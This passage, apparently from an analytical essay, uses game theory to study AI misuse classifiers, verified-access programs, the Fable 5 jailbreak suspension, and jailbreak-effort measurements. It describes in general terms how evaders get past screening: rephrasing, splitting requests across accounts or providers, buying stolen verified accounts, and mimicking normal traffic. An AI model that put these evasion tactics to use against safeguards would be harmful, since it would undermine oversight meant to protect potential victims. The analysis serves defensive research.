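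When GPT-5.5 flags a request as a possible cybersecurity risk, OpenAI lets the user rephrase it or join a program for verified defenders. Evaders can rephrase as easily as anyone else, so only joining the program gives the screener much new information.

### What a stated purpose is worth

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests for an exploit, 990 from honest testers and 10 from evaders. At first, 60% of the testers say that a client has given permission, but only one evader does. Because of this difference, the screener starts blocking requests that don't mention permission.

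| | Permission mentioned: honest / malicious | Not mentioned: honest / malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 594 / 1 | 396 / 9 |
| After evaders adapt | 594 / 10 | 396 / 0 |
| After everyone adapts | 990 / 10 | 0 / 0 |

Before the rule, a request without the sentence was 13 times as likely to be malicious as one with it. Once evaders adapt, the rule blocks 396 honest testers and no evaders. When the testers have also learned what to write, every request mentions permission, so the sentence no longer helps the screener distinguish between them, and 1% are malicious, as at the start. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it takes no effort or money, whether it is true or false. In the equilibrium of Balcan and colleagues, the classifier ignores features that the adversary can push across the boundary, and a stated purpose is an obvious candidate.

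An admission of malicious intent is more credible than a claim of good intent, because an honest user gains nothing by claiming to be a criminal. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes restrictions for approved security professionals, forbids any request that states malicious intent, whatever the user's level of access. A rule like this raises few false alarms, but it catches only evaders careless enough to state their intent.

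### Four kinds of cyber request

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
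| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The text of a request is most useful for screening when the request is clearly prohibited or clearly benign. For example, writing malware is prohibited and reverse-engineering it is benign, and a classifier can often distinguish requests for one from requests for the other.

Even in the prohibited category, the text doesn't prove the user is malicious. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software. It blocks them anyway because of their potential for harm and their frequent use in real attacks. In terms of the earlier threshold, the harm M from a miss is so large compared with the harm F from a false alarm that the screener can block without knowing who is asking.

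High-risk dual use is harder because M and F are both large. A penetration tester breaks into a client's systems to find weaknesses, and only the owner's permission distinguishes this from a real attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes the same point about an ordinary request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could lead to a patch or an attack.

### Judging harm apart from wording

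Even when the text does reveal the harm, a classifier may respond to something else in it. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested for this in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* with BELLS, a benchmark that varies how harmful a request is separately from whether the user asks plainly or uses a jailbreak. They compared five specialised screening systems with six general-purpose models, which they simply told to label each request harmful or benign. The table shows six of the eleven.

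| System | Type | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmful jailbreaks caught | False alarms on plain benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

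(The printed table appears to have the headings of its two detection columns swapped, judging by the paper's breakdown of plain requests by category.)

LLM Guard caught four in five harmful jailbreaks but almost no harmful requests in plain language, so it was evidently reacting to the jailbreak format. A summary post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that most of the specialised systems flag anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

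A jailbreak detector that ignores plain harmful requests may still be useful if the model refuses them. But Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answer questions that they label harmful when asked to classify them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour contradicted its classification on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. A service that relies on the model to refuse what the detector ignores will therefore let some of these requests through.

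Newer specialised systems have caught up with general-purpose models on plain requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The best specialised system, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of plain harmful requests with no false alarms and took 0.19 seconds per request. The best general-purpose model caught 93.5% and took 0.72 seconds. The difference in detection rates was not statistically significant.

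The median specialised system still flagged 50.4% of benign requests in jailbreak form, compared with 14.2% for the median general-purpose model. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but flagged 81.9% of the benign requests. Waibl and colleagues also found that newer or larger models in the same family mostly raise fewer false alarms without catching more misuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of benign requests in jailbreak form, down from 25.6% for its predecessor, while both caught about 77% of the harmful ones.

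Arguably, not all of these should count as false alarms. Honest users seldom write their questions in code, so a strange format is some evidence of bad intent. But evaders can change the format almost as easily as a stated purpose, and a screener that relies on format encourages them to find disguises that look ordinary.

The result on plain requests also has limits. The benchmark had 300 benign requests, and a system with a true false-alarm rate of 1%, which is far too high for screening rare misuse, would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline requests, conversations with several turns and real traffic, so their detection rates apply to requests whose harm is clear from the text and don't cover the dual-use requests in the middle of Anthropic's scale.

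### Harm spread over many requests

A short calculation shows how much evidence a classifier loses by judging each request alone. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an evader, whose plan needs 14 requests. Each request is innocent enough that evaders send it only twice as often as honest users. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, the odds that an account is malicious after k of them are

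2^k/10,000

After one request, the probability is 1 in 5,000, too low for any sensible threshold to block it. After ten, it is about 9%, and after all 14 it is 62%, which is enough to justify a human review. A classifier that scores each request separately would stay at 1 in 5,000 for all 14.

Spreading requests across accounts or companies has the same effect as the screener forgetting them. If the evader uses seven accounts for two requests each, no account's odds rise above 4 in 10,000. If the evader splits the requests equally between two companies' models, each company sees seven and estimates a probability of about 1.3%. A screener can recover the evidence by linking accounts, as the monitor described earlier does when it groups similar requests from all users. It can't link requests that went to a competitor unless the companies share information.

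A longer request history helps a screener only if honest users would not produce the same one. A security company may send all 14 requests every week. The evader looks no more suspicious after 14 requests than after one when compared with professionals rather than average users. Account-level monitoring then flags the honest customers who use the service most, so the screener still needs to know who its customers are.

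Such monitoring also reduces users' privacy somewhat, because the service must store their requests and staff may read the flagged ones. Anthropic requires data retention by default for everyone in its verification program, although organisations that already have an exemption for certain models can avoid it for internal use. OpenAI's verified access does not include zero data retention by default. A security team's stored text may describe unfixed flaws in its employer's systems, so a leak would help attackers. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

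### What a check has to cost

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can identify able applicants when every applicant claims to be able. A qualification can distinguish them even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as it is harder for less able people to get. Such a qualification is a costly signal, and it works because less able people don't find it worth getting.

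For verified access, the check separates honest users from evaders if two conditions hold:

cost of the check to an honest user < value of access to that user

cost of the check to an evader > value of access to that evader

Suppose the check costs an honest user $50 in time and paperwork, and access is worth $500 to them. They gain $450 by applying. For an evader, a false identity and the risk of getting caught would cost the equivalent of $5,000, and access is worth $2,000, so they would lose $3,000 by applying. Only honest users apply, so the screener can infer that an applicant is honest.

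If access becomes worth $10,000 to the evader, perhaps because a new model is better at finding software flaws, the evader gains $5,000 by applying. Both groups now go through the check, so passing it no longer separates them, even though the check itself hasn't changed.

The screener can't solve this with a fee. To deter the evader, the fee would have to exceed $5,000, and no honest user would pay that for access worth $500. It needs requirements that burden evaders much more than honest users. If every requirement costs an evader r times as much, honest users will accept the check only up to their own value of access, so separation is possible only when

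value to evaders < r × value to honest users

In the example, r is 100, so the limit is $50,000. The screener could restore separation by slightly more than doubling the burden on both sides. If r were 10, the limit would be $5,000 and no version of the check would work.

Monitoring can raise the evader's cost without adding much to the honest user's. The evader's $5,000 might consist of $1,000 for the false identity and a 40% chance that the service detects and reports the misuse, which would cost the evader $10,000. If better monitoring raises that chance to 95%, the total becomes $10,500 and the evader stays away again. A screener therefore has a reason to keep monitoring users after verifying them. But access may be worth far more than these amounts to someone planning a catastrophic attack, and the screener then has to rely on rejecting false applications rather than deterring them.

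Verification also changes what the screener can infer about users who don't verify. Suppose that 90% of the honest testers behind the earlier 1,000 exploit requests verify and none of the evaders do. The unverified requests then come from 99 testers and 10 evaders, so 9% are malicious instead of 1%. Blocking all unverified requests would affect a tenth as many honest users as before, but those 99 testers now look nine times as suspicious even though their behavior hasn't changed.

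### The programs of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI introduced verified access for cybersecurity in February 2026. It later added further tiers for users willing to prove they are defenders, and in August it divided the program into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's program has three levels and covers certain Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but does not list Fable 5.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
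|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, checking patches |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests, vulnerability research |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development |
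| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing critical infrastructure such as power grids |

Access levels can differ greatly in what they permit. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test with requests for advanced work such as exploit development. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specially trained model available only through Red access, completed 95.0%. Blue access removes the safeguards around the model, so the remaining refusals come mainly from the model's own training. A screener therefore has to change the model as well as the classifier to let verified users do this kind of work.

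Anthropic's requirements for Red Team Access show how a check can burden evaders much more than honest applicants. An in-house team can point to a recognised security certificate or to a bug bounty program that has paid outside researchers for at least a year. It must also name its leader and show its members' qualifications or published work. A genuine team already has most of this, so its main extra work is filling in the form. An impostor would have to build a record over a year or more, or steal someone else's. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, such as a public registry, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

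OpenAI forbids approved users from extending their access to customers or other outsiders. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product that a company offers its customers, and does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Without such limits, one genuine applicant could give access to any number of unchecked people.

### Who gets left out

Spence's conditions describe typical users, but some users need more effort than others to pass a check. An honest freelancer will not apply if proving a right to access takes $600 worth of effort and the access is worth only $500. Some people effectively cannot pass, however much effort they make. Individuals can't apply for the higher tiers at either company, although OpenAI says it has made exceptions. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and it rejects applicants under 18. Anthropic does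 not accept mobile driving licences, student cards or temporary paper IDs as proof of identity.

The companies can reply that most people lose little. Anthropic says everyday secure development needs no verification, and it aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. People who apply for a higher tier but qualify only for a lower one can use the lower one during the review. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked by Claude and getting approval a few days after applying.

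This reply is convincing for routine defensive work but much less so for advanced research. In OpenAI's test, an independent researcher with Blue access could get help with 2.0% of the advanced requests, almost the same as someone with no verification. Anthropic accepts small testing firms for Red Team Access, but a firm without the usual accreditation must be at least a year old, have two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. These rules exclude new firms because an evader could set up one that looks similar.

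Rejected applicants also have few ways to correct a mistake. OpenAI's support staff can't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. Withholding reasons is easier to defend here than for a blocked request, because an evader can't resubmit an application hundreds of times a day; Anthropic makes rejected applicants wait seven days before trying again. But an honest applicant with an unusual document may never find out what went wrong. Approved users can lose access too. After fixing a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI withdrew access from the affected Blue users and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of success.

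Some users may refuse the check because they don't want to hand over their documents. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds users' identity documents and selfies for Anthropic. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy or store the images. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports objections to the arrangement. A researcher who works under a pseudonym, or who distrusts the company, may value that privacy more than access.

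### Stolen accounts and insiders

A check raises an evader's costs by no more than the price of the cheapest way around it. In the earlier example, the evader wouldn't spend $5,000 on verification for access worth $2,000, but would buy a stolen verified account for $1,500 if a criminal market offered one. The buyer would also avoid much of the risk of investigation, because investigators would trace the account to its honest owner.

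OpenAI requires individual members with trusted cyber access to log in with a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, members who don't comply go back to ordinary access. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will no longer allow long-lived keys in that tier. If access is worth $2,000 to an evader over ten weeks, a stolen key that expires within a week is worth at most $200.

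These measures don't help if an attacker controls an approved user's computer while that user is logged in. Anthropic's higher tiers therefore also require organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. OpenAI accepts API requests to its GPT-6 Cyber model only from approved IP addresses. Each requirement makes theft harder but also burdens honest users, and small organisations probably find it hardest to meet them all.

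IT Brew (2025) quotes an analyst who objected that an earlier OpenAI program verified organisations but not their individual users. Even if a company is honest, one of its employees may not be, and an insider doesn't need to steal access to misuse it. If each approved user has a 0.1% chance of misusing access in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 2.5% with 25 users and 7.2% with 75, which are Anthropic's limits for Specialized and Red Team Access. Defense Access has no default limit. With 1,000 users the chance would be 63%, though each user could do less harm with Defense Access.

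Besides limiting numbers, Anthropic requires organisations in the higher tiers to carry out background checks, and allows only members of the team named in the application. In the earlier example, an insider doesn't need the $1,000 false identity, so only the risk of detection can deter them. A 40% chance of losing $10,000 is an expected penalty of $4,000, which deters an insider who would gain $2,000 but not one who would gain $10,000. Anthropic's data retention applies to approved users partly because their identity has already been checked and only their later behaviour can reveal misuse.

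Verified testers can also exceed their permission, for example by using approved access against a system whose owner never agreed to a test. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. This confirmation is still only a statement, but it comes from an identified organisation that can lose its access if the statement turns out to be false. An anonymous user who claims to have a client's permission risks only an account that may cost a few dollars to replace.

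## What deployed AI classifiers show about the predictions

The games lead to four predictions that can be checked against the record of deployed AI classifiers. Screeners will block some honest users on purpose, evaders will make their activity look more normal, a patch will shift evasion without ending it, and a penalty will deter evaders only if it is hard to escape. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns its own products. It also omits undetected evasion, so it shows what screeners do better than it shows how much misuse gets through.

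### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 sent Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model.

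Anthropic said at launch that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that they were stricter than ideal. In SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, IBM security researcher Valentina Palmiotti complained that Fable 5 rejected anything remotely related to cybersecurity, even a request to read a blog post. Another researcher found that asking for secure code triggered the classifiers.

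Within days, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the US or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

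The government has publicly given few reasons for the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not disclosed the order itself. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says officials spoke of a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". It also says that researchers at several other companies had bypassed the safeguards, and that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

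Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic considered the findings minor. In its later tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that new releases would almost stop if every developer had to recall models over narrow bypasses.

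The comparison with other models suggests that an attacker would have gained little from what the Amazon researchers unlocked, because it was available elsewhere. It doesn't show how much more the same method could have unlocked. On that question, Anthropic relied on thousands of hours of testing in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak. CNAS described the severity as contested, and outsiders cannot settle it without seeing the Amazon report and the government's evidence.

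Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that targets the reported behaviour. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 became available again on July 1, 19 days after the suspension. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. His explanation does not establish how serious the bypass was. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

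According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it flags a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so someone using the Amazon method would presumably lose little from the switch. In the earlier formula for partial rewards, this means that s, the share of the reward a flagged evader keeps, would be close to 1. The fallback is a serious obstacle only for tasks that Opus 4.8 can't do.

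### Blocking honest users on purpose

Anthropic made its safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin resembles the shifted threshold, which still let through the evaders who started just above it. Anthropic similarly expects what it calls minor jailbreaks to get requests inside the margin past the classifier, but not clearly harmful ones. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass was a minor jailbreak.

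This is an interpretation, because Anthropic says the margin both helps against jailbreaks and makes up for the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Those mistakes would justify blocking some honest users even if no evader disguised anything. Anthropic describes the margin as adjustable but doesn't give the classifier's scores, the margin's size or an estimate of what an evader loses by disguising a request, so outsiders can't tell how much of the margin is a response to evasion.

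The model also reduces suspicion to a single score, which is a poor fit for the retraining after the Amazon report. Anthropic taught the classifier to recognise a particular behaviour rather than just lowering the threshold for every request, and the extra false alarms came from coding and debugging, which can look similar. This is closer to the harder case in strategic classification, where each malicious request resembles its own set of harmless ones and the screener must choose which harmless requests to block by mistake.

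A two-player game does not easily explain why Anthropic made the change. The company considered the behaviour harmless, so by its own estimate the harm M from missing it was close to zero and the additional false alarms were a pure loss. The decision makes more sense if M includes what the government might do. Anthropic's best public model had gone off the market because of a bypass the company considered harmless. A screener who faces that risk will block more honest users than the harm from misuse alone would justify.

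The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Other users therefore got the model sooner, but biologists could not use it for most of their work. The retrained classifier of August 2026 mainly helped clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no miss rate. The 85% drop in fallbacks may therefore have come with some additional misses.

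Anthropic loosened its restrictions on cybersecurity in September. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* announces about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of the drop comes from a new rule that lets users search for vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Such a rule reduces blocking even if the classifier is no more accurate than before. The shifted-threshold model would allow this relaxation if other AI models had begun to offer the same help, because evaders would then gain less by getting past the classifier. Complaints from paying customers also give Anthropic a reason to loosen restrictions, so the change is weak evidence for the shifted-threshold model.

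### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

The number of honest users a screener has to block also depends on how well its classifier separates them from evaders. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which learn from synthetic examples based on written rules, show how much this separation can improve. Anthropic described the first generation in 2025 and the second in 2026. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports results for both, focusing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

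| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Additional compute | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% more than without the classifiers | 0.05% |
| Result against attacks | Success rate down from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks found by testers | One | None |

The first generation of classifiers judged the user's request and the model's answer separately. An improved classifier reads them together, which cut testers' successful attempts by more than half but increased compute by 50%. To reduce compute, Anthropic first screens all traffic with a probe, a simple classifier that needs much less compute because it reuses numbers the model already computes while it writes. The probe sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage, where a probe and the larger classifier decide together.

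The 4.4% is the attacks' success rate, which depends on which attacks were in the test, so it can't be compared directly with the single vulnerability that testers found in more than 1,700 hours. The other second-generation figures also come from different models. Anthropic measured refusals during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and calculated the compute cost for Claude Opus 4.0.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 blocked requests in a million, down from 3,800. This average over all traffic doesn't show most of the burden on honest users who work in dangerous fields of science, because most requests to an AI service have nothing to do with those fields. If one request in 200 does, and all the refusals fall on those requests, the classifier refuses 10% of them. A service could block every such request and still report a refusal rate of only 0.5%.

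According to SC Media, Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards use the same kind of two-stage design, but Anthropic gave the model a larger margin than any earlier one. In the games, higher stakes would explain this. A more capable model increases both the harm from a miss and the evader's gain from passing, and either increase is a reason to block more honest users with the same classifier.

### Moving towards what looks normal

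In the mimicry game, evaders copy the behaviour of normal users and accept a smaller reward as a result. Anthropic asserts in its August post that sophisticated actors do this by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, but the post includes no cases or numbers.

In Anthropic's later tests of the first-generation classifier, the attacks that still worked made harmful exchanges look harmless to it, but they also made the model less useful. Under some of these jailbreaks, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, fell from 74% to as low as 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Anthropic expected attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability, and the automated attack tested by Zhu and colleagues later preserved more of it.

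However, successful attacks might look normal simply because classifiers block requests that look suspicious. The requests that get through will look more normal than the rest even if no evader has changed anything. To show that evaders move towards normal behaviour, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and find that they disguised their requests after being blocked. The figures for successful attacks don't include such sequences, though a service's own logs could.

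The game also predicts, more exactly, that evaders account for the same share of every kind of request that the screener flags only some of the time. Checking this would require the true number of malicious requests of each kind, including those the screener missed. Testers can't provide that number, because they are trying to defeat the classifier and may choose a kind of request without regard to how much it would be worth to a criminal.

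The Amazon bypass is ambiguous for a related reason. If Anthropic is right that the bypass unlocked only routine defensive work, it's hard to tell whether the researchers disguised a harmful request as a normal one or just got an answer to a normal one.

### What a patch changes

The figure of over 99% for Fable 5's new classifier applies to one technique, just as the adversary-aware spam filter's results applied to one fixed disguise at a time. Someone who kept using the Amazon method would need more than 100 tries per success on average, so they would probably do better to look for another method. Anthropic gives no success rate for variations on the method.

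Anthropic expects evasion to continue. It says making any model fully robust is probably impossible, and it has opened a program for reporting new jailbreaks and begun setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. In the system card for Fable 5.1, it reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which does not rule out many less serious ones.

Even if patches don't end evasion, they can make it harder, and the time that skilled testers need is a rough measure of the difficulty. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives more detail on the times of 10 minutes and 7 hours mentioned earlier. Both are for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse, on leading systems released six months apart. A publicly known weakness was enough on the earlier system, while the later one required the testers to develop something new. The table lists these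 times alongside later tests that CNAS, SC Media and Anthropic describe.

| Target | Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | AISI | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| Later system | AISI | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Second-generation Constitutional Classifiers | Red-teamers | Over 1,700 hours | One high-risk vulnerability |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Within 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
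| Fable 5 | Public bug bounty | About 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for specific, simpler tasks |
| Fable 5's safeguards on Opus 4.8, early version | Trajectory Labs | 5 days | One working exploit |
| Fable 5 | AISI | A few hours | Jailbreak for single questions about vulnerabilities and exploits |
| Fable 5 | AISI | About 2 days | Some multi-step actions, but no complete long task |

How much an hour of testing reveals depends on the tester and the task. If every hour had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, 1,700 hours without one would suggest, at 95% confidence, that finding one takes more than 500 hours on average. AISI's experts needed about seven hours on other well-defended systems. Bug bounty totals include many hours from people with little chance of success, so a large total is weaker evidence about a skilled evader than a few hours from a specialist team. AISI also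 warns against treating its Fable 5 times as a measure of robustness, because the test was short and required new methods for long tasks.

Automated testing can at least keep the attacker constant. In Anthropic's internal tests, automated attackers had up to 400 turns and could go back a step whenever the safeguards blocked them. They succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic says it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more realistic ones. The improvement is large, but the tests covered only one kind of attacker, and Anthropic built both the attacker and the safeguards.

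The additional hours would deter attackers who earn little from each use of a jailbreak more than those who earn a lot. Suppose an expert's time is worth $200 an hour. Finding a jailbreak then costs about $33 on AISI's earlier system and $1,400 on the later one. A fraudster who makes $10 per use after other costs would need four uses to profit on the earlier system and more than 140 on the later one. If the provider usually finds and patches a jailbreak after 50 uses, the longer search makes the fraud unprofitable. An attacker who needs ten answers worth $1,000 each would still come out $8,600 ahead, and the search would have to take more than 50 hours before it cost more than the answers were worth. In SC Media's article, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks similarly calls such protections speed bumps that are unlikely to stop attackers with time, resources and motivation.

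Skill is a barrier as well as money, since few people can do this work. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its own experts. But a novice can use a jailbreak that someone else has found, and AISI's universal jailbreaks reliably produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The number of hours therefore measures only the effort needed to find a jailbreak. How much time and money a later user needs depends on whether the finder publishes the method, sells it or keeps it secret.

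Jailbreaks can also become easier to find again. CNAS reports that this happened from February 2026 because of a new automated method from AISI, a month after Anthropic's record of 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak. So far, both sides seem to keep finding new methods, whereas the spam game predicted that evaders would return to old disguises once the filter stopped screening for them. In one external test of Fable 5, none of 30 publicly known techniques got it to answer any harmful cybersecurity request.

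When one service patches a weakness, evaders can also move to another service. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, while others took experts many hours to break. The difference came mainly from how much effort developers had put into their defences. More capable models were hardly more robust, and a model's score on science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Safeguards on open models are even weaker, because users can remove them.

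The hours it takes to get past the best-defended models therefore matter only for capabilities that other models still lack. According to SC Media, Anthropic predicted around the time of Fable 5's release that other companies could offer similarly capable models with fewer protections within 6 to 12 months. AISI says strong defences provide a buffer period in which software makers and governments can prepare before the capability becomes cheap and widely available.

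### Bans and the price of coming back

The usual penalty at an AI service is a ban, and Anthropic publishes the number it imposes in its Transparency Hub. The figures cover the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The last column is calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
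|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

The ban count depends on how many people use the service, how good the detection is and which rules Anthropic enforces, as well as on how many people attempt misuse, so these numbers do not show that bans fail to deter. The latest edition also mentions breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported countries, whereas earlier editions mention only the usage policy. Some of the increase in 2025 may therefore come from counting more kinds of breach, and some of the banned users may only have signed up from an unsupported country.

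The totals also count accounts rather than people. If the average banned user had come back nine times, 1.45 million bans would represent 145,000 people. The proxy network described earlier had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, which could make up over 1% of a half-year's total. The prediction about penalties implies that such a network would expect bans and keep operating despite them, and it evidently did. However, this is only one case, and Anthropic knows about it only because it detected the network.

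A better test of deterrence would compare how often banned users return when a new account is easy to open and when it is hard. A provider could try this by changing its phone or identity checks in only some countries. It would still see only the users who returned to its own service, so it couldn't tell those who moved to a competitor from those who gave up.

The number of successful appeals is weak evidence of how many honest users lose their accounts. The 1,700 successful appeals in the second half of 2025 equal about 0.12% of that period's bans, which would be close to the share of wrongful bans only if almost every wrongly banned user appealed and won. If users who never appealed were innocent at the same rate that appeals succeeded, there would be about 47,000 wrongful bans. The true figure could be lower, because guilty users have less reason to appeal, or higher, because reviewers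 reject some valid appeals. When a replacement account costs a few dollars, an honest user may also find it easier to open a new one than to appeal, which would put them in the same position as an evader who does so.

Anthropic no longer relies on bans alone against distillers, the companies that copy its models. With Fable 5.1, it removed a feature that distillers had commonly exploited, but so far only from API accounts created after the release. Until Anthropic extends the change to all accounts with its next models, a distiller banned from an older account cannot regain the feature by opening a new one.
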